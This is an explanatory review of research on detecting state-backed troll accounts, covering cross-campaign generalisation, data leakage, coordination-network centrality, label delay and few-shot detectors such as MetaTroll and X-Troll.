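A detector can have a macro F1 below 0.5 and still flag trolls at a higher rate than genuine users. If it flags 10 of 100 trolls and 5 of 100 genuine users, its F1 is 0.17 for trolls and 0.67 for genuine users, so its macro F1 is 0.42. A detector that flags nobody scores 0.33. The low scores on unseen actors may therefore come from detectors that treat almost every unfamiliar account as genuine.

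The order of the six earlier detectors hardly changes between the first column (in-domain) and the last, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. The main exception is BERT, which beats the propagation network in-domain but loses to it in every other column. For these six, Tian and Rizoiu therefore go too far when they call a detector's in-domain rank a weak guide to its performance elsewhere.

The in-domain scores are much worse at predicting how much each detector will lose. The six detectors are within 9 points of one another in the first column but 35 points apart in the last. Adding the two versions of Tian and Rizoiu's own detector lowers the rank correlation to about 0.54. The version trained on one campaign has the second-best in-domain score in the table but the second-worst score on an unseen actor in a later period. The version trained on 12 campaigns has a slightly lower in-domain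 score, but it scores 0.62 on an unseen actor, compared with 0.43 for the other version. A developer who chose between them by in-domain score would pick the one that does worse on an unseen actor.

The scores for unseen actors are based on little data. Among the held-out campaigns, Ghana and Nigeria supply 70 troll accounts and Saudi Arabia 33. The GRU supplies another 70, if it counts as separate from the other Russian operators. Tian and Rizoiu report standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06 in these two columns for the six earlier detectors. These come from training each detector five times with different random starting points, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with other actors.

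Tian and Rizoiu write that they kept only campaigns with at least 60% English posts. Yet they held out the Chinese set of May 2020 for testing, and according to The Nation, most tweets in that set were in traditional Chinese. If those tweets were in the test, the change of language may explain some of the loss on later campaigns by known actors.

Other researchers have had better results across actors. Gabriel and colleagues reported strong generalisation among Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. *IOHunter* reported better results than earlier methods across operations from six countries. Tian and Rizoiu's comparison partly supports this, since IOHunter did best of the six earlier detectors in every column of their table. But scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers differ in their controls, their share of trolls and what they classify, so comparisons within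 one paper are more reliable.

### Withholding a year

Tian and Rizoiu also tested how much a detector depends on recent data. The table gives the F1 of the version trained once on archived campaigns.

| Training period | Test period | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Early 2020 | 0.69 |
| 2018–early 2020 | Late 2020 | 0.78 |
| 2018–2020 | 2021 | 0.74 |
| 2018–2019 | 2021 | 0.55 |

When 2020 was withheld from training, the score on 2021 fell from 0.74 to 0.55. Part of this drop could be due to the training data being smaller, not just older. A researcher could check by removing the same number of older examples instead and comparing the two scores.

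Comparing the first and last rows avoids that problem because the training period is the same in both. F1 fell from 0.69 on early 2020 to 0.55 on 2021. But the test campaigns differ, and those from 2021 may have been harder to detect. Neither comparison isolates the effect of age, but both suggest that it matters. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a detector against simulated opponents, and its score fell less when they withheld 2020, from 0.86 to 0.79.

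The public archive ends in 2021, so a detector trained only on it would now face a gap of about five years, much longer than the one in this test.

### Leaks that raise a score

A leak is any information in training or testing that the detector would not have in real use. Some leaks are easy to miss because the campaigns appear to have been kept separate.

The same account may be in both the training and test data. For example, this could have happened to anyone who trained on the IRA file from before Twitter's 2019 correction and tested on Venezuelan accounts. Tian and Rizoiu set each detector's threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate, then measured recall on every account in four complete archive files. The detector trained on 12 campaigns found 90% of the IRA accounts from 2018. But that file has exactly as many accounts and tweets as the IRA campaign in the training data, so the detector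 had apparently trained on many of the accounts it was scoring. Its 42% recall on the GRU file is a better guide to how it performs on an unfamiliar operator.

Reused text causes a similar problem. If a researcher randomly split the Doppelgänger accounts that repeated the same few dozen posts into training and test sets, almost every test account would contain text from the training data, and a detector could identify the account by memorizing that text. Putting all copies of a post in the same set prevents this. Different campaigns can also share text, such as the motivational quotes that Saeed and colleagues found in the posts of four countries' trolls. A detector could legitimately use these quotes, but the researcher should also report the score without them, because the next operator may not post the same ones.

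Information from the test period can leak into a detector through its features. A list of the 5,000 most common words, or of the 25 political sites that trolls share most, has to come from the training data alone. If the researcher compiles it from the whole archive, data from the future campaign influences the detector before the test begins. Account profiles can also leak information. A follower count recorded on the day an account was removed reflects months or years of activity, and the count available to a detector in the account's first week would be much lower. Tian and Rizoiu tested the six earlier detectors on completed account histories, so those scores do not show how early each detector could have caught a troll.

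The genuine users who serve as controls should come from different pools in training and testing, just as the trolls should come from different campaigns. If the controls share a pool, the detector is tested on familiar kinds of genuine users, and the test may estimate missed trolls realistically but underestimate false alarms. Random controls would also have let the detector use topic to tell trolls from genuine users, which Tian and Rizoiu avoided by matching the test controls to the held-out campaigns.

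Equal numbers of trolls and controls are convenient for comparing detectors but make a score look better than it would be in use. IOHunter's 0.72 on an unseen actor in a later period could result, for example, from catching 72% of trolls and wrongly flagging 28% of genuine users. On the balanced test, 72% of flagged accounts would be trolls. If trolls made up 1.4% of accounts, as in the earlier worked example, the share would be

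0.014 × 0.72 / (0.014 × 0.72 + 0.986 × 0.28) ≈ 0.035

or about 27 genuine users for every troll. Raising the threshold would improve this ratio but miss more trolls.

### A checklist for reading a claimed score

1. **What separated the test accounts from the training accounts?** If a paper says only that it used "held-out data", assume a random split.
2. **What did the detector classify?** Ezzeddine and colleagues reported an AUC of about 99% for stretches of an account's activity but about 91% for whole accounts. A moderator who has to decide whether to suspend an account needs the second figure.
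3. **How many unseen actors were in the test, and what was the worst result?** Look for the number of accounts as well. One of Tian and Rizoiu's four recall figures, 76%, comes from a file with only five accounts, so each account is worth 20 points.
4. **Who were the controls?** They should come from the test period and include people who discuss the same subject, preferably some who organise openly.
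5. **What would a trivial program score?** Work out the result for flagging everybody and for flagging nobody on the same test.
6. **What were the recall and the false-positive rate at one threshold?** Either figure can look excellent at the expense of the other. Saeed and colleagues' figure of up to 94% on unseen campaigns, for example, is a recall. The researcher should also have set the threshold without using the test campaign's labels.
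7. **What would the precision be at a realistic share of trolls?** The formula above needs only the recall, the false-positive rate and an estimate of that share.
8. **What did the detector receive from the new campaign?** MetaTroll was designed to adapt from a few labelled accounts, and a coordination network needs several accounts that are active at the same time. Neither may be available when a campaign starts.
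9. **How old was the newest training example when the test began?** Compare this with the label delay where the detector will be used. A score that depends on last month's trolls is of little use to someone who gets confirmed examples a year late.

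## Which signals carry over from one campaign to the next

A detector keeps working on a new campaign only if it relies on something that the new operators also do. Subjects and hashtags change with each assignment, so researchers have looked for signals that depend less on topic. The table lists four such signals.

| Signal | What the detector measures | What it needs | Accounts it tends to miss |
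|---|---|---|---|
| Posting software and habits | Sending applications, posting hours, share of retweets, writing style | Account profiles and a sample of posts | Staff who post by hand from ordinary phones |
| Action sequences | The order in which an account posts, shares and replies | A time-ordered activity log, in some versions with other users' reactions | Trolls who mostly hold conversations |
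| Coordination network | How many other accounts behave the same way | Many accounts observed over the same period | Personas that work alone |
| Network plus content | Position in the network, with links or text | Both kinds of data | Accounts with few posts or connections |

### Posting software and habits

Saeed and colleagues examined the 50 applications that 19 campaigns used most often to send tweets. Seven were scheduling tools such as Hootsuite and IFTTT, which together sent 15.6 million messages. On average, 30% of a campaign's messages came from these tools, and in two Venezuelan campaigns nearly all did.

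Other applications were counterfeits. Twitter required every application to have a unique name, so somebody registered "Twitter for Android" with an extra space before the last word. The campaigns sent 106,636 tweets from it. One Venezuelan and three Chinese campaigns used it between 2013 and 2015, which may mean a vendor sold the same software to both countries. If so, the signal would carry over to any operator who bought from that vendor, for as long as the product stayed in use.

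Saeed and colleagues found only two messages from the counterfeit applications in a 1% sample of tweets from 2022, and concluded that only state-backed accounts used them. But that sample was taken years after the campaigns had used the fake Android application most. In a sample from 2017, the team found 2,696 accounts that had posted from it, and their classifier flagged only 116 of these. Either the classifier missed most of the trolls, or the application had many ordinary users.

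Another doubt is that some of the 116 flagged accounts may have belonged to sincere campaigners. The words that distinguished the flagged accounts included "igualdad" (Spanish for equality), "8m" (a common name for International Women's Day) and "admtvosenlucha", which looks like an abbreviation of "administrative workers in struggle".

The sending application contributed little to the classifier's success. Three of the classifier's 45 features describe software, and a version trained on those three alone had an F1 of 0.64. A version trained only on profile and account data reached 0.96, one trained only on posting hours reached 0.89, and one trained only on writing style reached 0.87.

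The two most useful single features were the share of retweets and the number of mentions per tweet, but neither is a reliable guide to a new operator. Retweets made up as much as 78% of one campaign's tweets, but the average troll account retweeted less than the average genuine one (16% of tweets against 31%). A high share of retweets may therefore suggest a troll in one campaign and a genuine user in another. Trolls averaged 9.1 mentions per tweet, against 0.6 for genuine users. Nine mentions are hard to fit into tweets that averaged 15 words, so part of this gap may come from differences in how the team collected or counted the data for each group.

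To test transfer, the team trained a classifier on each campaign and ran it on all the others. The classifier trained on the 2018 IRA accounts did best, finding 24,247 of 25,667 accounts, which is the source of the "up to 94%" figure. The smallest campaigns made poor training sets, especially a Russian one with a handful of accounts.

The paper gives one pooled figure for each training campaign instead of a score for each pair of campaigns, so it doesn't show which pairs had poor results. The detector trained on the IRA campaign found 94% of the accounts it was tested on and missed 1,420. The seven smallest test campaigns, including those from Catalonia and Bangladesh, have about 1,040 accounts in total, so the detector could have missed all of them and still found 94% overall.

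This result looks much better than those of text models on unseen actors, partly because posting hours and account age are informative in any language, while a model trained on English words has little to use in a Chinese campaign. But the test was also easier, because the controls were random Twitter users. A similar model, a random forest using account statistics, had a macro F1 of only 0.44 on unseen actors when tested against Tian and Rizoiu's matched controls.

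The IRA version of the classifier also wrongly flagged 11 of 629 other random users, or 1.75%. Its precision would be about 43% if trolls made up 1.4% of accounts, and about 5% if they made up 0.1%. Precision would probably be lower still among political activists, who resemble trolls more than random users do.

Habits also change with the software. Saeed and colleagues reply that evasion hampers operators, because one who gives up scheduling tools has to post by hand and one who retweets less reaches fewer people. That is a fair point about scheduling, but renaming a counterfeit application takes little effort. Some operators post by hand anyway. The IRA's staff in Ghana, for example, used Twitter's real Android application, which the software features would treat as normal. Outsiders also can no longer see which application sent a new post.

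### Action sequences

Ezzeddine and colleagues based their Troll Score only on what an account does and how others react. They paired four kinds of account action with three kinds of feedback. Of the 12 possible pairs, 11 are usable, because the data can't show when an account received no feedback and then did nothing.

A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information about earlier steps, labels stretches of up to 200 pairs as troll-like or not. To score an account, the program moves a window along its history one pair at a time. The Troll Score is the share of windows that the network labels troll-like. An account with 300 pairs has 101 windows of 200 pairs, so if the network labels 91 of them troll-like, the score is 91/101, or about 0.90.

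The team tested this on 342 IRA accounts and 1,981 genuine users who had discussed the 2016 election. About 80% of the trolls scored at least 0.8, and 95% of the genuine users scored 0.02 or less. Without the feedback, the network recognised almost none of the trolls' stretches of activity. The team attributes this to trolls pursuing their agenda whether or not anyone responds, while ordinary users post more when others encourage them. If so, the signal comes from being paid to post, and the next operation's staff will also be paid.

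The evidence that the Troll Score carries over to new campaigns is weak. In a second test, the team looked for 145 accounts from several countries' operations, mainly Iran's, Cuba's and Uganda's, among people discussing the 2020 election. F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the Russian trolls of 2016. But it is unclear from the paper whether the network was trained on the Russian trolls or on the new accounts, and the test measures transfer only if it was trained on the Russian trolls. Two classifiers that used text, one of them Im and colleagues', did better in both tests, with an F1 of about 0.98 in 2016 and 0.90 in 2020. Their scores fell by about as much as the Troll Score's did.

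On Reddit, behaviour was a better signal than text. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) compared 99 IRA accounts with about 12,000 ordinary users. They described each account by its behavioural policy, meaning how often it takes each action in each situation. The simplest way to estimate a policy is to count actions. An account that started a new thread after 15 of the 20 comments it received would have a rate of 75% for that action in that situation. They also used two machine-learning methods that infer a policy from an account's whole sequence of activity. They cut the ordinary users' histories to the same lengths as the trolls' so that length could not distinguish the two groups.

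The best policy method had a macro F1 of 0.95, simple counting 0.94, and a text classifier 0.91. The gap between counting and text was much larger after only three actions, when counting reached 0.91 and text 0.74. Trolls often began with several new threads in quick succession, while new users usually began by replying to other people.

Replacing 40% of the actions with random ones reduced the counting method's score only to 0.91. This tests robustness to messy data more than to evasion, since an operator would choose actions that look genuine. In a simulation of hijacked accounts, where the first half of each account's history came from a genuine user, the policy method did no better than text (both about 0.86) and its results varied more. This result matters for operations like Spamouflage, which uses accounts with earlier histories.

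All 99 trolls came from one campaign, so the study cannot show whether another operator's staff behave the same way, and some probably don't. In 81 of the 99 accounts, the main activity was starting threads or commenting directly on them, with almost no replies to other commenters. The three accounts that the detectors consistently missed mostly replied, and one devoted 77.5% of its actions to replies. Schneider and colleagues found no sign of state influence in what these three wrote, so they may be labelling errors or accounts that staff used privately. But most of the tweets that ISD sampled from suspicious pro-China accounts in 2020 were replies. A detector that had learned that trolls rarely reply would probably have classified those accounts as genuine.

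A builder using the Troll Score also needs other users' reactions. The takedown archive does not contain them, so someone must collect them before the platform removes the accounts. The team required at least ten actions and ten reactions per account, so Doppelgänger's seed accounts, which posted once each, would not have qualified.

### Building a coordination network

An account can look normal by itself even when dozens of others do the same things at the same time. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè et al., 2023) describes how to find groups of accounts that act together like this. It uses 49 million tweets from operations in six countries and from users who discussed the same subjects.

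The following example is invented. An operation runs accounts A, B, C, D and G, while E and F are genuine.

| Account | Links shared | Retweets within a minute | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Obscure website | Politician 1 | 0.88 |
| B | Obscure website, newspaper article | Politician 2 | 1.00 |
| C | None | Politicians 1 and 2 | 0.88 |
| D | None | Politician 1 | 0.62 |
| E (genuine) | Newspaper article | None | 0.54 |
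| F (genuine) | Newspaper article | None | 0.54 |
| G | A page nobody else shared | None | 0 |

1. **Weight the links.** Sharing a rare link is better evidence of coordination than sharing a popular one. Each link's weight is the logarithm of the number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. The obscure website gets ln(7/2) = 1.25 and the newspaper article gets ln(7/3) = 0.85.
2. **Compare every pair of accounts.** Cosine similarity is 0 if two accounts share no links and 1 if they share the same links in the same proportions. For A and B it is 1.25/√(1.25² + 0.85²) = 0.83. For B and E it is 0.56. Any pair above 0 gets a connection.
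3. **Repeat for fast retweets.** Connect accounts that retweeted the same person within a minute of the original post. This connects A, C and D through the first politician, and B and C through the second.
4. **Fuse the graphs.** Connect two accounts if either graph connects them. B is now connected to A, C, E and F.
5. **Rank the accounts by centrality.** An account is central if it has many connections, especially to other central accounts.

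The measure in step 5 is eigenvector centrality. An account's score c is the sum of its neighbours' scores divided by a constant λ:

cᵢ = (1/λ) × Σ cⱼ, summed over the accounts j connected to i

λ is the graph's largest eigenvalue, here 2.84, and the scores are scaled so that the highest is 1. For A, whose neighbours are B, C and D, this gives (1.00 + 0.88 + 0.62)/2.84 = 0.88. A threshold of 0.6 flags four of the operation's five accounts and neither genuine user.

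Earlier methods kept only the most similar pairs. In this example, the most similar pair in the link graph is E and F, who score 1.00 because each shared only one article, the same one. A similarity threshold of 0.9 would flag only these two, both genuine users. Luceri and colleagues found that ranking by centrality instead raised precision by an average of 0.42 with similar recall, although they used the labels to choose the best threshold for each method.

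Their full system also connects accounts that retweeted the same posts at any speed, used the same sequence of hashtags or wrote similar text. They ranked accounts by centrality, and the table gives the AUC for each type of connection.

| Operation | Fast retweets | Same retweets | Same links | Same hashtags | Similar text | All five fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
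| Russia | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Iran | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Egypt and UAE | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

No single type of connection works for every operation. Hashtag sequences do well for Cuba but are barely better than guessing for China. Fusing the types into one graph protects against choosing the wrong one, but it raises the average score only slightly, from 0.82 for shared links alone to 0.84. The fused graph was the second-worst choice for Egypt and the UAE.

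This method's main advantage for new campaigns is that it doesn't learn from old ones. It calculates similarity and centrality from current data, so only the threshold carries over. Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on accounts' positions in the fused graph. With all six countries' operations in one graph, it had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70. But they never left a country out of training, so it is unknown how well the classifier transfers to an unseen actor.

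The scores may also be too high because of the controls. The Chinese troll accounts have almost 60 times as many tweets each as their controls, the same imbalance that Seckin and colleagues describe. This gives a troll account far more chances to match another account's links or retweets, even without coordination.

#### Fans, activists and lone personas

Genuine groups also coordinate. Suppose the example also included four fans of a singer who all retweet the singer within a minute. Each fan is connected to the other three, so this group has a λ of 3, higher than the first group's 2.84. If nothing connects the two groups, the group with the higher λ receives all the centrality, so every fan would score 1 and every troll would score 0. Connections between groups make the effect less extreme in real data, but a large fan club or protest movement can still outrank a troll farm.

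Luceri and colleagues recommend a strict threshold, which kept precision above 99% in their data but missed more trolls. They also advise using the method alongside other tools. The strict threshold helps protect people who happen to post about the same subject as the trolls. It protects organised campaigners less, because the controls were individuals who had used the same hashtags rather than members of groups that plan their posts together.

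Lone personas cause the opposite error, because a detector that looks for coordination can miss them. Luceri and colleagues deliberately leave them aside, and even within known operations, some accounts matched no others. The fused graph contained 97% of the Russian accounts but only 84% of the Chinese and 87% of the Iranian accounts. A persona that relies on other accounts to find an audience may still be detectable, because those accounts leave traces. The Spamouflage accounts of 2026, for example, got most of their likes and reposts from one another. But a persona that attracts real followers, or whose operator buys an account that already has them, can do without such help.

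### Networks combined with content

The most direct evidence that a signal can carry over to a different state comes from Gabriel and colleagues. They connected two accounts if both had shared at least ten of the same links within 15 minutes of each other, then combined each account's position in this graph with the websites it linked to. They did not use the text of posts.

Some websites would have identified a particular operation, so the team removed them. For each site they calculated

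γ = (site's share of the trolls' links) / (site's share of the genuine accounts' links)

and dropped every site with γ above 0.54. A site that made up 0.4% of the trolls' links stayed only if it made up at least about 0.74% of the genuine accounts' links. The detector therefore had to work with sites that were more popular among genuine accounts than among trolls.

They then tested each detector on a later campaign by one state, after training it either on that state's earlier campaign or on the other two states' campaigns. The table gives the F1 of a simple neural network.

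| Test campaign | Trained on the same state | Trained on the other two states |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2020 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| China, 2020 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Iran, 2021 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Training without examples from the right state lowered the score by at most about two points. The type of model also mattered. Logistic regression's average score over the three states fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Removing the tell-tale sites helped too, and F1 on later campaigns fell almost steadily as the team let more of them back in. AUC did not fall in the same way, which suggests that the detector still ranked accounts well but that its threshold no longer suited the new campaign.

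These results apply only to busy, well-connected accounts. The team kept trolls that had been active for at least three months and had at least 300 tweets and 200 shared links, including at least ten links that other accounts had also shared. This excludes lone personas and the month-old accounts that Doppelgänger used. The graph also covered each operation's whole recorded history, while a detector in use would have only the activity to date.

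The Chinese test set also has a problem. Its 4,201 accounts would have more than 1.2 million tweets if each had at least 300, but Twitter's entire Chinese release of 2020 contained 348,608. Either the team did not apply the 300-tweet minimum to this set or the accounts came from another release, so the Russian and Iranian rows are safer evidence.

The time window matters too. Gabriel and colleagues found that the Chinese and Iranian accounts removed in 2019 rarely shared the same link within a minute of each other, while the sets removed later did so much more often. A detector that used only a one-minute window would have found little in the earlier campaigns. A fifteen-minute window allows for slower coordination, but it also connects more genuine users reacting to the same news.

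In Tian and Rizoiu's benchmark, too, the best of the earlier detectors was IOHunter, which combines a network with text.

Saeed, King and Huang (2025) combined the two differently in *ALETHEIA* (unrelated to the company Alethea). Their detector uses a graph neural network that describes each account by its own features and a summary of its neighbours' features. On the IRA's Reddit accounts, the network alone had an F1 of 0.94, and adding text raised this to 0.96. On X, where they had no text from genuine users, the network alone scored between 0.95 and nearly 1 for operations from five countries.

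None of these scores measures transfer, because the training and test accounts came from the same campaign. The results on X have a more basic weakness, which is that the archive contains only the trolls' posts. The graph therefore shows whom the trolls replied to, retweeted or mentioned, but nothing that genuine users did, so an account that contacted anybody is almost certainly a troll. The Reddit data includes genuine users' activity, but the team built the graph around known trolls, using people who had replied to them or reposted their material, and someone looking for a new operation does not yet know which accounts to start from.

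### Should a detector ignore the topic?

The argument for ignoring topic is that a new assignment changes what staff write about but not what they need to achieve. Gabriel and colleagues argue that an operation must link to outside websites and have many accounts promote the same material to have much effect. Both activities leave traces in a network whatever the subject. The small performance losses in their tests are consistent with this argument, as is the drop in performance from adding operation-specific websites.

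Topic is very useful while a campaign lasts, which is one argument against leaving it out of a detector. The text classifiers in Ezzeddine and colleagues' comparison beat the Troll Score by about eight points in each election. Leaving topic out would reduce accuracy for no benefit when the goal is to find the rest of a partly exposed network.

Even a signal that is independent of topic can reflect one organization's work habits. The IRA retweeted far more than the GRU, and its Reddit staff started threads where other operators might reply. Coordination seems to vary less than such habits, but it does not distinguish a state operation from a sincere movement. That was the main reason the 2020 network classifier, which used legitimate communities as controls, did much worse on unseen campaigns. Gabriel and colleagues used journalists, random users and widely shared accounts as controls, which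 may be why their detector appeared to transfer much better.

Language models strengthen the case against relying on text. Copied posts, such as the motivational quotes in four countries' campaigns, are easy to match, but a model can reword a message for every account at almost no cost. Luceri and colleagues compare the meaning of posts instead of their exact words, so rewording alone would not defeat their method. But an operator could have the model give each account a different argument for the same position, and then no two posts would have to be similar.

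Ezzeddine et al. and Schneider et al. both reply that behaviour is harder to fake than language. This argument was more convincing when a person had to decide each action. Software that writes the posts can also choose when to publish them and whether to reply. Tian and Rizoiu's simulated accounts learned to avoid detection by retweeting less and waiting longer. Gabriel et al. expected AI to make realistic personas cheap, and in 2023 they classed such personas as undetectable if they also coordinated slowly.

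An operator has less freedom to vary where its posts lead, because accounts meant to bring readers to a website must link to it, however differently they write. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around this by using many addresses that lead to the same content, and they suggest comparing the pages behind the links instead of the addresses. That would help against an operation that copies one article to several domains, but not against one like Storm-1516, which can pay an influencer to tell the story without linking to anything.

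## What retraining can and cannot fix

Retraining on newer examples can fit a detector to a new campaign's hashtags, posting hours and retweeting habits, but only after someone has confirmed that some accounts belong to the campaign. It therefore helps against the rest of that campaign and later ones like it, but not at the campaign's start.

### Label delay in a Russian campaign

Label delay is the time from the start of a campaign until confirmed examples of it are available for training. It can be long, as it was for the GRU's accounts, some of which posed as people in Syria while others attacked NATO. The dates below come from Stanford Internet Observatory's *Fronts & Friends* (2021) and *Analysis of February 2021 Twitter Takedowns* (2021), and from Tian and Rizoiu.

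| Date | Event | Who has confirmed examples, outside Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | First archived tweet | Nobody |
| 2016 | Regular posting begins | Nobody |
| November 2019 | The network posts its most-liked English tweet, a report from southern Idlib in Syria | Nobody |
| End of 2020 | Last archived tweets | Nobody |
| 12 February 2021 | Twitter shares the data with Stanford | One research group |
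| 23 February 2021 | Twitter announces the removal and publishes 69 accounts and 26,762 tweets | Everybody |

Outsiders waited about five years, counting from 2016. By then the accounts were gone, so a detector retrained on them could look only for accounts that Twitter had missed and for the operator's next network.

Twitter's staff had confirmed examples before the data was published, but only after investigating, and Twitter did not suspend the accounts until its investigations were complete. Publication could add more delay. Twitter announced the removal of 130 Iranian accounts on 30 September 2020 but did not publish their data until 23 February 2021, nearly five months later.

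Much shorter delays can also reduce accuracy. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested image classifiers that had to label each new batch of images immediately but received the correct answers a set number of batches later. When classifiers had to identify where photographs were taken, accuracy was 20.2% with no delay, 15.8% with a delay of 10 batches and 11.7% with a delay of 100. The first 10 batches of delay caused about half the loss in accuracy, while increasing the delay from 50 to 100 batches lowered it by only 1.1 points. More computing power recovered only part of the loss.

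These figures do not apply directly to troll accounts. But if the pattern does, cutting an outsider's delay from five years to four would hardly help, while cutting a platform's delay from weeks to days might help a lot. The best time to retrain is as soon as investigators confirm new accounts. Retraining on a fixed schedule achieves little if the troll accounts are the same, unless the controls have changed.

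### Which examples to retrain on

Label delay affects trolls much more than controls, because a builder with access to a platform's data can collect new control accounts at any time. Retraining with new controls can correct some false alarms, even without new troll labels. In the earlier worked example, the detector wrongly flagged a sincere user of an old campaign hashtag. If many new controls use that hashtag, retraining will lower its weight.

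Some of the new controls may be undetected trolls, however, and the detector would then learn to treat the current campaign's habits as genuine. This matters little if trolls are rare in the sample. A more serious problem arises if all the trolls date from before 2022 and many of the controls from 2026. Recent names and events then appear only in the controls' posts, so the detector learns to classify anyone who mentions them as genuine, including current trolls. The builder has to leave such words out of the features until newer trolls are available, even when keeping the old controls.

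Another option is to train mainly on old examples that resemble the new, unlabelled accounts. Csaba and colleagues designed a method that does this in three steps:

1. The classifier guesses the label of each new item.
2. The program looks through its stored examples for items that have this label and similar features.
3. It trains on those stored examples.

The method did better than every alternative tested, and in some tests it recovered all the accuracy lost to the delay in getting labels. By contrast, none of 12 existing methods that learn from unlabelled data beat waiting for the labels, given the same computing budget.

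With troll accounts, this method could make a detector worse. If the detector misclassifies a new troll as a genuine user, the method will retrieve similar genuine accounts and train the detector on them, which reinforces the error. Like other ways of reweighting old examples, the method suits covariate shift but not concept shift.

### Learning from five accounts

If a detector needs only a few confirmed accounts, a builder can retrain it earlier in a campaign. MetaTroll, which Tian and colleagues trained on six English-language campaigns and tested on four others, was designed for this. It reads up to 20 recent posts from each account, and its training has three stages:

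1. **Shared model.** The program trains BERT to distinguish trolls from genuine users in all six campaigns together.
2. **General adapter.** It freezes BERT's weights and adds an adapter, a set of small extra layers with far fewer weights. The adapter then practises learning from a few examples at a time.
3. **Campaign adapters.** Each campaign gets its own copy of the adapter and its own classifier. The classifier averages the model's representations of the labelled trolls and of the labelled genuine users, then assigns each new account to the closer average.

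The practice in the second stage is called meta-learning. The program draws a few labelled accounts from one campaign and makes a trial adjustment to the adapter's weights, Ψ:

Ψ′ = Ψ − α∇L(Ψ; the few labelled accounts)

L measures the model's errors, and ∇L is the direction in which they increase fastest, so the adjustment reduces them. The program then tests the adjusted weights Ψ′ on other accounts from the same campaign and changes the original weights accordingly:

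Ψ ← Ψ − β∇L(Ψ′; the other accounts)

α and β set the size of each step. Over many rounds, Ψ becomes a starting point from which a few examples are enough. When a new campaign appears, the program copies the adapter and makes only the first kind of adjustment.

The table shows accuracy on the four test campaigns, where guessing would give 50%. The standard meta-learner has the same training but no campaign adapters.

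| Test campaign | Trolls in the data | BERT, 5 labels per class | Standard meta-learner, 5 | MetaTroll, 5 | MetaTroll, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 35 | 50% | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| IRA, 2020 | 20 | 52% | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| Uganda | 334 | 56% | 61% | 75% | 78% |
| China (Xinjiang) | 3,440 | 60% | 71% | 81% | 85% |

Ten labelled accounts barely help plain BERT, but they are enough for a model already trained on other campaigns. Campaign adapters are one way to get this benefit, but another few-shot text classifier came close, averaging 74% with five labels per class compared with MetaTroll's 76%.

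The IRA result is based on only 20 trolls. The experiment also drew its five labelled trolls at random from the whole campaign, whereas the first five that an investigator finds are more likely to be the clumsiest. A detector trained on them may miss the careful ones.

MetaTroll did worse in other languages. With a multilingual model in place of BERT, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 74% across eight campaigns and was lowest on a Chinese operation that posted in French, English and Chinese. Adding features from the accounts' images, including any text in them, raised accuracy on that campaign from 63% to 73%.

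### Keeping old skill

Operators often return to old methods, so a detector should still recognise earlier campaigns after an update. But if the detector uses the same weights for every campaign, training on a new one can overwrite what it learned from the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

To measure forgetting, Tian and colleagues updated each model on the GRU, IRA, Ugandan and Chinese campaigns in turn, with five labelled accounts per class. The table gives accuracy on the GRU campaign after each update. The last column shows a BERT model that has a separate adapter for each campaign but was not trained on other campaigns first.

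| Latest campaign learned | Standard meta-learner | MetaTroll | Separate adapters, no meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| IRA | 68% | 73% | 62% |
| Uganda | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| China | 58% | 71% | 51% |

MetaTroll forgets little because later updates do not change its GRU adapter. The model in the last column also has a GRU adapter that later updates do not change, yet its performance fell almost to chance. Tian and colleagues write that this model suffers little forgetting, but their own figures contradict this.

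The likely cause is how these models choose an adapter. Accounts come without a campaign label, so the model runs every adapter and accepts the most confident answer. Each new adapter adds another chance that the most confident answer is wrong. Storing old skills separately is therefore not enough, because the model also has to select the right adapter.

MetaTroll has this weakness too. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 70% on the IRA campaign and from 75% to 69% on the Ugandan one, and both drops exceed the 5% that the paper gives as the upper limit. The sequence had only four new campaigns, and a system with dozens of adapters might lose more. Because the adapters are separate, the most confident one also suggests which campaign an account belongs to. After all four updates, that suggestion was right 84% to 87% of the time.

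A simpler way to prevent forgetting is to keep the old accounts and mix them with the new ones at every update. Csaba and colleagues used this approach for their basic classifier because an earlier comparison had found it the most effective method for the same amount of computation. It suits troll detection because the datasets are small enough to store and retrain on in full. The 20 campaigns Tian and Rizoiu used have about 59,000 troll accounts in total. The drawback is that one set of weights then has to work for operators with conflicting habits, such as the IRA and the GRU.

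### Language models with few or no labels

Large language models have learned a lot about politics and propaganda, so they might need few labelled accounts or none. In an early test, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara, 2023) used Llama 2 with no examples, with one example tweet of each kind, and after fine-tuning. These methods matched and often beat earlier detectors on later activity by accounts absent from the training data. Giving the model several kinds of information about an account at once reduced performance.

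Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added expert knowledge to a language model in *X-Troll*. They trained one adapter on 586 troll tweets in which experts had marked whom the writer was judging, how, and in what persona. They trained two others on diplomats' messages to recognise propaganda and its techniques, and a fourth to detect trolls directly. The system combines the four using learned weights and highlights the words behind each decision.

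The best version of X-Troll had an F1 of 0.65 with no labelled accounts, 0.68 with one example and 0.72 with five. GPT-4 scored 0.52, 0.57 and 0.62 with the same numbers of examples in its prompt. With five examples, MetaTroll scored 0.69, and X-Troll's base model fine-tuned without the expert adapters scored 0.68, so expert knowledge added about four points. More labels made a much larger difference, and the fully trained system reached 0.89.

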